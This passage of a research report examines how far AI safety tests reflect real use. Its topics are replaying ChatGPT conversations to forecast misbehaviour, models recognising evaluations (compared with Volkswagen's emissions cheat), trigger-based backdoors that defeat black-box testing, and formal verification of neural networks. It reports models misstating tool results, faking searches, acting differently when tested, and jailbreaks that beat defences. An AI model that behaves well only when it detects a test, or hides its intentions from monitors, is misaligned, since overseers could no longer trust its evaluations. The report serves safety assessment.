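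### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured how similar the prompts were in wording and, using a small neural network, in meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

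That is roughly what one would expect, since most people don't ask a chatbot for help with crimes. Kaur says the result applies only to ordinary traffic. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Nobody can check this without a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

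An assessor also can't convert the similarity scores into a value of M. Two sets of prompts might share few words and still cause failures equally often, or look almost the same but differ in the one detail that matters. The measured gap is a reason to distrust a claim that assumes the benchmark is representative, but it can't be used to work out how wrong the claim is.

A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions during training, whereas most real questions are new to it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of how models are evaluated, lists this as one reason a score can overstate how well a model generalises. Ulurmak and Kurban propose continually replacing the questions, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

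Even if test prompts matched real ones word for word, the harm could differ, because it depends on who reads the answer. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without a profile and once with one.

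Without a profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5, meaning safe. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability, so the rating without a profile was slightly too low for that group.

This gap remained when Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question, as real users might when they ask for advice. Answers for the most vulnerable clients improved to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who saw no profile. It made no significant difference whether the added facts were those that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to share. The two lists largely overlapped.

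The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers didn't check their AI judge against human experts, and each theme had only three profiles per level of vulnerability. The size of the gap could change with a different judge. But a human or AI scorer who sees only the text can't know whether the person asking about a crash diet has an eating disorder.

### Replaying real conversations

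If invented prompts don't resemble real ones, developers can take test inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Then a grader, an AI model with fixed instructions, counts how often each known kind occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

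The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across a series of GPT-5 models. About half of these kinds involved forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers compared the forecasts with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. For example, unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In real use, unsafe answers in this category fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies,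 and the simulation had predicted a similar fall.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had revised them after the model's release. A selection of the results, per 100,000 replies, shows how uneven they were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
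| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. The simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of about a factor of three.

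Overall, the simulation did not clearly outperform the simple assumption that rates would stay the same. It came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, under a rule the researchers had chosen in advance, was no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours that assumption. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for 8. Developers most need warnings about these larger changes, but they can't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

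To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any difference came from the simulation's software, which caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real software, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the simulation and the product used different systems to generate replies, and they have since fixed it. Outside assessors could have the same problem if they get the right prompts but run the model in a slightly different setup.

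The comparison with real use also can't reveal faults in the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses some kind of misbehaviour, both numbers will be too low and the forecast will look accurate. Kempermann and colleagues' result suggests that a grader might miss harm to vulnerable users.

Outsiders normally have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and the forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but any assessor could make such forecasts for any company's model they can access. It is less clear that the forecasts would be as accurate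 for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Why replay can't find the worst case

A replay estimates the failure rate only for the kinds of ordinary use it samples. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, programmers who connect their own software to the model, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed the company to use their data. M is infinite for any failure that happens only under those excluded conditions.

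Even a large sample can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would see it about once a day. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers calculated that a sample of 700,000 conversations would very probably reveal anything that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. This assumes that their audit detects anything that appears ten times or more. The evidence for that is thin, because the audit has been tried on only one new misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

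Attackers also look for whatever works and then repeat or share it, so an input that was absent from last month's traffic can become common within days of a release. A more capable model may attract new attackers, and if it has new tools, no old conversation will show how people might misuse them. Williams and colleagues warn that even methods for oversampling dangerous cases would fail if the old conversations don't bring out what the new tools make possible.

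They therefore recommend using replay alongside stress tests, in which the assessor directly tests the most demanding inputs. Checking a claim that a skilled attacker will fail after a week of trying requires a stress test, because a random sample of conversations might not include one. The difficult prompts that predicted everyday rates badly could still be useful in such a test. However, a red team's success rate is a poor guide to how many users will receive a harmful answer on an ordinary day.

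### Long tasks, real tools and other agents

Most tests so far consist of one reply to one message. Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their ChatGPT forecasts, so single-reply tests may be good enough for ordinary chat. Agents are different because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Suppose each call has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful. Harm would then occur in about 0.1% of test runs that stop after 10 calls, but in about 3% of jobs that take 300 calls.

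Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. By the 200th call, the agent's inputs include files it wrote and error messages it caused, so a new model that works differently will create situations that appear nowhere in the old model's records. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, and a longer job contains more such failures. Chatbots can also build up a long history, since several companies now let theirs remember earlier conversations. Kempermann and colleagues' study did not cover this.

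If an unreleased agent has tools with real effects, testing it on live systems may cause the damage that the assessor is trying to predict, as AISI found when its agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. An assessor who disconnects the agent from those systems needs something else to answer its tool calls.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model simulate the tool responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session's record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the simulating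 model lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which means the third model did about as well as guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the original sessions. A new model that takes a different route through the task is harder to test, because the old record contains fewer of the answers it needs. The realism test also depends on the judging model, and a more perceptive one might have told the simulated sessions from the real ones. The simulation can include only the consequences that the simulating model generates, which may leave out the unusual ones that most worry an assessor.

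Inputs are even harder to predict when agents interact, because one agent's output can become another's input. In AISI's July runs, later agents acted on messages that an earlier one had left online. A test that starts each agent in a fresh, empty environment would not have included those messages. The Codex study replayed sessions one at a time, so it would also miss this kind of interaction unless the original record contained messages from other agents.

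Use inside the developer's company combines many of these conditions. Staff may give an unreleased model long jobs and access to the company's code before any outsider has tested it. A forecast based on public chats has little bearing on such work. OpenAI left employees out of its ChatGPT study and examined their use separately through Codex sessions, including only sessions for which it had a complete copy of the code. Williams and colleagues say that a public substitute for such data would need its own validation. Until a validated substitute exists, outsiders who want to replay this work will need the company's records.

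## What can be verified if the system can recognise a test?

A test built from realistic inputs can still mislead if the system detects the test and behaves differently during it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that did this. Outsiders found the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, without seeing the software.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

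American regulators certified a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues instead drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. Their five routes covered highways, city streets and mountain roads, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

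One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide (NOx, a group of polluting gases) that the American standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the standard except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet when the first two cars ran the official cycle in the California regulator's laboratory, both passed, emitting about half the permitted NOx or less. The researchers didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens.

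Thompson and colleagues checked some innocent explanations. The cars had low mileage and showed no fault codes. Their engines were already warm, which should have kept emissions down, since cold starts usually raise them. But the measurements couldn't show why the cars emitted so much. The second car met the standard on flat highway at a steady 120 km/h, and this might suggest a design that performed badly in harder driving.

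It took regulators to establish the cause. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its Californian counterpart demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, and that in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

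Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed this, because the result was accurate for the conditions in the laboratory. Europe responded by adding a road test. According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), a working group had been developing one since January 2011, well before the scandal. New models have had to pass it since September 2017. The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which allows for measurement error. The factor began at 2.1, then fell to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit was therefore 168 at first, then 114, and is now 88.

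The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars by European Commission scientists. Most of the diesel cars approved under the old rules exceeded their laboratory limits, and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits, at least within the range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles the rules describe.

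### Can a model tell, does it say so, and does its behaviour change?

Volkswagen deliberately installed its test-detecting software, but an AI model can develop a similar ability in training without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. An assessor mainly needs to know whether the model's behaviour changes, but its ability to recognise a test is easier to measure.

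Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave records of GPT-5.2's activity to a fresh copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests ranged from competition maths to coding tasks and tests for scheming. They often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests involved users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that behaved well only when it classified a conversation as a test would look safe in nearly every evaluation, but would have that reason to behave well in only about one real conversation in twenty.

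Smaller models are much worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

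Much of the models' ability to recognise tests came from recognising a format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well before scored at about chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because a crude clue is enough to identify a test if every test contains it and real use rarely does.

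Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for remarks about being evaluated. Williams and colleagues found explicit remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about the oversight process in general, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of those test runs. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of these tests when asked, so an assessor can't treat the absence of such remarks as evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

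The rate at which a model mentions that it is being tested can also change during training. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied an experimental training run in which this rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A rise like this could mean that the model recognised more tests, or only that it more often mentioned the ones it recognised.

To find out whether behaviour changes, researchers have to compare matched prompts. Nayan and colleagues define a "safety validity gap" as

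gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|,

where S is a safety score, such as the refusal rate, and c₁ and c₂ are two versions of the same task that differ in how test-like they seem. For 2,587 pairs of prompts, they described the task to a small DeepSeek model once as real and once as hypothetical. It refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was "real" and 10.7% when it was "hypothetical", a gap of 5.8 percentage points. But the model hardly complied more often (11.4% instead of 11.2%). Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which already made up 72% of the total. A hypothetical request is also not quite the same thing as a test.

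A second experiment put 200 harmful requests to 35 models in several framings. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time with the original wording, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer. The average gap between the last two framings, one percentage point, is the closest to what an assessor wants to know. Individual models varied much more, and one complied 30 percentage points more often when told the situation was hypothetical.

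With an AI judge as the scorer, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the original wording, compared with only one when the scorer was a simple keyword search. On harmless prompts the average difference was 0.14 points, so noise in the software doesn't explain the larger gaps.

In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the gap depended on the framing, although they describe benchmark scores as optimistic. The models best at spotting tests were the least affected by changes in framing (correlation −0.79). This was the only significant result among the 15 correlations they checked between different measures of evaluation awareness. An assessor who knows how well a model detects tests therefore still knows little about what it does with that information. The models tested were small by current standards.

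For the strongest models, outside assessors often can't separate these questions at all, as AISI's doubts about its simulated supply-chain attacks showed.

### How wrong can black-box testing be?

In black-box testing, the assessor sends inputs and examines outputs without looking inside the network. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) examines how badly such testing can fail for a model that reacts to a trigger, a feature that is rare in tests but common in use. The trigger can be ordinary. In one of Srivastava's examples, it is snow, which a self-driving car rarely encountered in testing but often encounters where its owner lives.

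Suppose an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains a trigger, which raises its harm rate by L. The trigger appears in a test input with probability ε and in a real input with probability δ. By the rule of three, an assessor needs about 3/ε random test inputs for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger.

Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error after m random test inputs. Whatever method the assessor uses to estimate the harm rate in deployment, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

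(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where the last factor is the chance that none of the inputs contains the trigger.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of all real ones, and the unsafe model always does harm when it appears. The harm rates are zero for the safe model and 50% for the unsafe one. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the trigger, and the formula gives an error of at least 12 percentage points. A simpler argument gives a larger error. If both models produce the same test results, the assessor has to give both the same estimate, and even the best compromise, 25%, is wrong by 25 points for either model. In the previous section's calculation, a clean result would put no useful limit on the harm rate, because the trigger is 500,000 times as common in use as in the test.

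Choosing each input based on earlier answers might help in practice, but Srivastava constructs a family of models for which it doesn't. Their triggers are scattered at random, so every new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and the probability that m inputs include one is at most mε. The guaranteed error is only about εL/4, though, or one in four million in the example above, because scattered triggers are, on average, just as rare in use as in tests.

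Srivastava further assumes that the real environment supplies a secret that the assessor doesn't have and can't feasibly guess. Triggers can then be common in use even though no tester could feasibly find them, and no practical amount of testing would distinguish the two models. The proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

These bounds all concern the worst possible model, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces one. They also assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of its fault when the trigger is absent. Real models may well show near misses, which an assessor could use as evidence.

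Access to the model's internals changes the calculation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, in this case to detect whether the trigger has switched the model's behaviour. Suppose a probe correctly flags 90% of the inputs with the trigger and correctly passes 99% of those without it. If it flags 5% of real inputs, the share that contain the trigger is

(0.05 − 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 4.5%.

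The number of samples needed now depends on the probe's accuracy and the precision the assessor wants, not on how rare the trigger is in tests.

However, this calculation also assumes that the assessor has a sample of real inputs, which would be very useful even without a probe. If half of all real inputs contain the trigger, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one in a sample of ten contains it, and the assessor could run the model on all ten and look for harm. A probe adds more when the harm is hard to see in the output. But to measure the probe's accuracy, the assessor needs examples in which the trigger is known to be active, which the tests lacked.

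Srivastava's correction of the harm rate for the probe's mistakes also seems to contain an error. If a probe is right 90% of the time, a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, and all of those inputs but no others lead to harm, the formula estimates the harm rate on trigger inputs at 56% instead of 100%. The preprint's exact sample sizes are therefore unreliable, though the general point about what probes depend on still holds.

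### What the remedies have achieved

Since models often recognise tests by their format, the easiest remedy is to make the tests look less like tests. Nayan and colleagues tried this on questions about whether a model's developers are overseeing it. Even neutral paraphrases significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models. Rewriting the questions lowered one Google model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

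A probe trained on the original questions still separated test-like from deployment-like questions almost perfectly when applied to the rewritten ones, scoring at least 0.98. The network still contained the information even when the model's answers no longer reflected it. An assessor therefore can't confirm that a test is realistic just by asking the model. What the probe detected is less clear. A small follow-up experiment suggested that it was formatting features rather than a clear concept of being tested.

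Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures (identifying tests, remarking on them and reasoning about oversight), the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For standard tests, the rates often differed from real use by a factor of hundreds. This is the best result so far for any of the remedies, but it comes from an easy case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When developers test a new model this way, the previous replies come from an older model, and the new one might detect the change in style.

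Researchers can also intervene in the network directly. Nayan and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that distinguished tests from deployment, and pushed the activity along it at three layers while the model answered harmful requests. Attacks succeeded less often when they pushed towards "deployment" and more often when they pushed towards "evaluation", with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. Random pushes of the same size had no such effect. So the signal influenced behaviour, although in the opposite direction from Volkswagen's software.

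An assessor could use this method to rerun a test with the signal pushed towards "deployment" and see whether the harm rate changes. If it rises, the original result was probably too favourable. If it stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because the direction may have been wrong or the push too weak. In three other models, pushing at a single layer had little effect. The method also requires access to the weights, which outsiders usually have only for open models.

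Evidence from actual use avoids most of these difficulties, and it exposed Volkswagen. When Williams and colleagues check their forecasts after a release, they also search the real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They found none for GPT-5.4. For the categories that involve dishonesty, their graders read the model's private reasoning, but the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Outsiders typically can't see that reasoning. In forecasts from public chats, leaving it out increased the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

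Evidence from use arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk. The EPA's list of affected cars goes back to the 2009 model year, six years before Volkswagen's admission. Repairs may also achieve little. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reports that manufacturers of various brands had recalled more than 10 million vehicles, with only a small effect on NOx emissions according to the limited data available. Waiting for evidence from use is a reasonable way to learn about common, mild failures, but not catastrophic ones.

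### Is any test realistic enough?

A sceptic can object that a test's realism is always relative to what the model can detect. OpenAI's researchers found that an AI judge couldn't tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, but a more capable model might notice something that judge missed, and its developers wouldn't know. A test that is realistic now may become easy to recognise as models improve.

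Road emissions tests for cars face the same objection. Manufacturers know the range of speeds, temperatures and altitudes that the European test allows, and the European Court of Auditors warns that they may optimise cars for that range and leave them dirty outside it. It suggests testing cars already in circulation under conditions beyond the official ones. If those conditions vary enough, and manufacturers can't predict them, the surest way to pass is to build a car that is clean in all conditions. The test doesn't have to be undetectable if most ordinary driving looks like a test.

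The same reply partly works for AI models. If tests come from real traffic, a model can't behave well on everything that resembles a test without also behaving well in much of its actual use. The assessor also doesn't have to fool the model every time. Suppose the model fails to recognise 1.1% of test runs, the highest share that GPT-5.2 missed in any group of standard tests, and misbehaves in a tenth of those. It would then misbehave in 0.11% of all runs, and about 2,700 independent runs would have a 95% chance of showing at least one instance.

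That calculation needs an estimate of how many tests the model fails to recognise, and the same objection applies to that estimate. The assessor can use the model itself as the detector, as Williams and colleagues did, but a model that hides what it has noticed would make the tests look more convincing than they are. The unrecognised runs may also be the ones that gave the model no opportunity to misbehave. For ordinary misbehaviour, the assessor can get around this by checking forecasts against real use after release. No test so far can rule out a rare, deliberate act that the model saves for real opportunities, so the assessor has to rely on safeguards that would work even if the model attempted it.

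## Can a safety property be proved for every input?

A proof covers every input in a defined set, including those no tester would try, so it could in principle rule out even a harmful act that a model would commit only when it had a real opportunity. For example, a program that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. Testing them all would take centuries, but a proof needs only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first; otherwise it returns the second. The answer is correct in both cases, which proves the program correct for every pair without running it.

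A proof also requires less trust than a test. Finding a proof can take great skill, but a short program can check the finished proof line by line, so an outsider doesn't have to trust whoever found it. The outsider still has to read the proven statement and decide whether it is the one that matters.

### How neural-network verification works

A neural network is a long formula, so people can prove things about it. The most common property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a chosen input, such as a photograph. A program called a verifier searches for the proof. For photographs, ε usually limits how far each colour value may change.

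Suppose a tiny network takes one number x and has two neurons:

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

Its output is y = 1.5 − a − b, and its answer is "safe" whenever y is positive. At x = 0 the output is 1.5. The property to prove is that y stays positive for every x within ε = 1 of zero.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which isn't enough to prove the property. This is a false alarm, because the calculation allows a and b to both equal 1, but a = 1 requires x = 1 and b = 1 requires x = −1.

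Branching removes the false alarm. When x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y is at least 0.5. When x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and y is again at least 0.5. Every allowed x falls into one of these cases, so the property holds.

Tighter bounds can achieve the same result without branching. Over this range, a never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and b never exceeds the line (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels, so a + b is at most 1 and y is at least 0.5.

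With ε = 2 the property is false, because x = 2 gives y = −0.5. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network once.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools therefore use straight-line bounds first and split into separate cases only where those bounds are too loose.

Randomised smoothing offers a weaker certificate for networks that are too large for these methods. The assessor adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer as the answer of a new, "smoothed" system. If that answer has a probability of at least p (more than one half) under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed system gives the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts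 a probability into a number of standard deviations. The assessor can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. For example, if 1,000 noisy copies all produce an answer chosen beforehand, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.69. The certificate covers only the smoothed system, so the product must also add the noise and use the most common answer.

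### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

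One benchmark uses 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. In earlier work, checking some safety properties of these networks took days, and some attempts never finished. Three tools have now proved or disproved the property in all 186 of the benchmark's cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The 94% figure gives too favorable a picture, because nearly a third of the cases concern two tiny sentence classifiers and have a limit of 20 seconds each. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 image cases chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty.

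A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though some of those cases let only a single pixel change. It proved only 123 of 200 cases for the competition's vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters and share their basic design with language models.

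Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 cases. This may be right, but the competition can't confirm it, because the organisers accept "the property holds" unless a rival tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed any images for which they found one. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere in the competition, and eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

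Verifiers don't yet have to supply proofs that someone else can check, although the organisers list this as a long-term goal. Until they do, an outsider who reads "verified" is trusting a large and complicated program. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 cases without a penalty. If each result came with a proof, an outsider could check it without having to consider how the program was written.

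A proof may also describe an idealised network that differs slightly from the one in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 50 cases about a cruise-control system, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while two other tools found counterexamples in 17 cases. At least one case must have received both answers, yet the organisers penalised nobody. To allow for rounding, their rules tolerate a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001.

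Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One image classifier, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would survive a change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value, which a person would hardly notice. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled 57.2% correctly, and the share with a proof fell to 35.5%.

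### Results on language models

Transformers are hard to verify because they repeatedly multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The graph of such a product is saddle-shaped, and the flat surfaces that verifiers use as bounds fit it badly. The errors build up from layer to layer. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reduce these errors by combining two flat bounds for each product. They tested the method on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, and they say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

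In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to show, for example, that one part of GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, keeps its highest attention weight on the same word when the input changes slightly. The changes apply to the lists of numbers that represent words and were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other real text lies that close, so the result doesn't cover changing even one word. For results across many layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor, so these results aren't strict proofs. With a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, each sample took about 45 minutes.

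A different approach fixes the prompt and examines every response the model might give. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished branch, and automatically passes or fails each finished response. Suppose responses with a total probability of 60% have passed and 5% have failed. The remaining 35% are undecided, so the chance of an acceptable response is certainly between 60% and 95%, and more computation narrows that range.

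BEAVER works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in VNN-COMP. Wadhwa and colleagues used it to look for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language, and identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. Proving that a prompt is safe is harder. To show that fewer than one response in 10,000 fails, BEAVER would have to find passing responses that make up more than 99.99% of the probability, and long answers spread that probability over an enormous number of texts. Each result also covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew conclusions about many prompts from a random sample, so those conclusions have the same statistical limits as testing.

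*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that provable guarantees don't yet exist for most defences of language models. But it makes a more optimistic prediction, that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Why "causes no serious harm" is harder to prove

Proving that an AI system causes no serious harm requires a mathematical definition of "serious harm", which faster verifiers would not provide. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They rely on substitutes, such as a search for certain strings or a trained classifier, and their guarantee is only as good as the substitute. Any check of the response alone will miss harm that depends on who receives it. For an agent, the definition would also have to cover the consequences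 of its actions.

The set of inputs is also hard to specify, as VNN-COMP's sentence classifiers show on a small scale. One of them is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all of them in this 30-dimensional space, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across the two classifiers, the best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. But a user's paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

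An assessor could instead define the set as every possible text up to some length. This definition is precise because the set is finite, but the set is so large that the bounds would probably be useless. It also leaves out whatever websites, files and other agents return during a long task, unless those count as inputs.

A verifier also can't prove a false claim. AISI's automated jailbreaks got past even the best-defended systems in 2026, so a perfect verifier checking the claim "this model never helps with an attack" would presumably return a counterexample. Developers would first have to build a system for which the claim is true.

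Claims about physical consequences also require a model of the world. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a neural network keeps a small quadrotor drone stable. To make this manageable, the benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to approximate them. Two tools settled all 80 cases, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs apply only to the approximate drone, and a real one might still crash in a gust that the approximation doesn't represent.

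### The case for guaranteed safe AI

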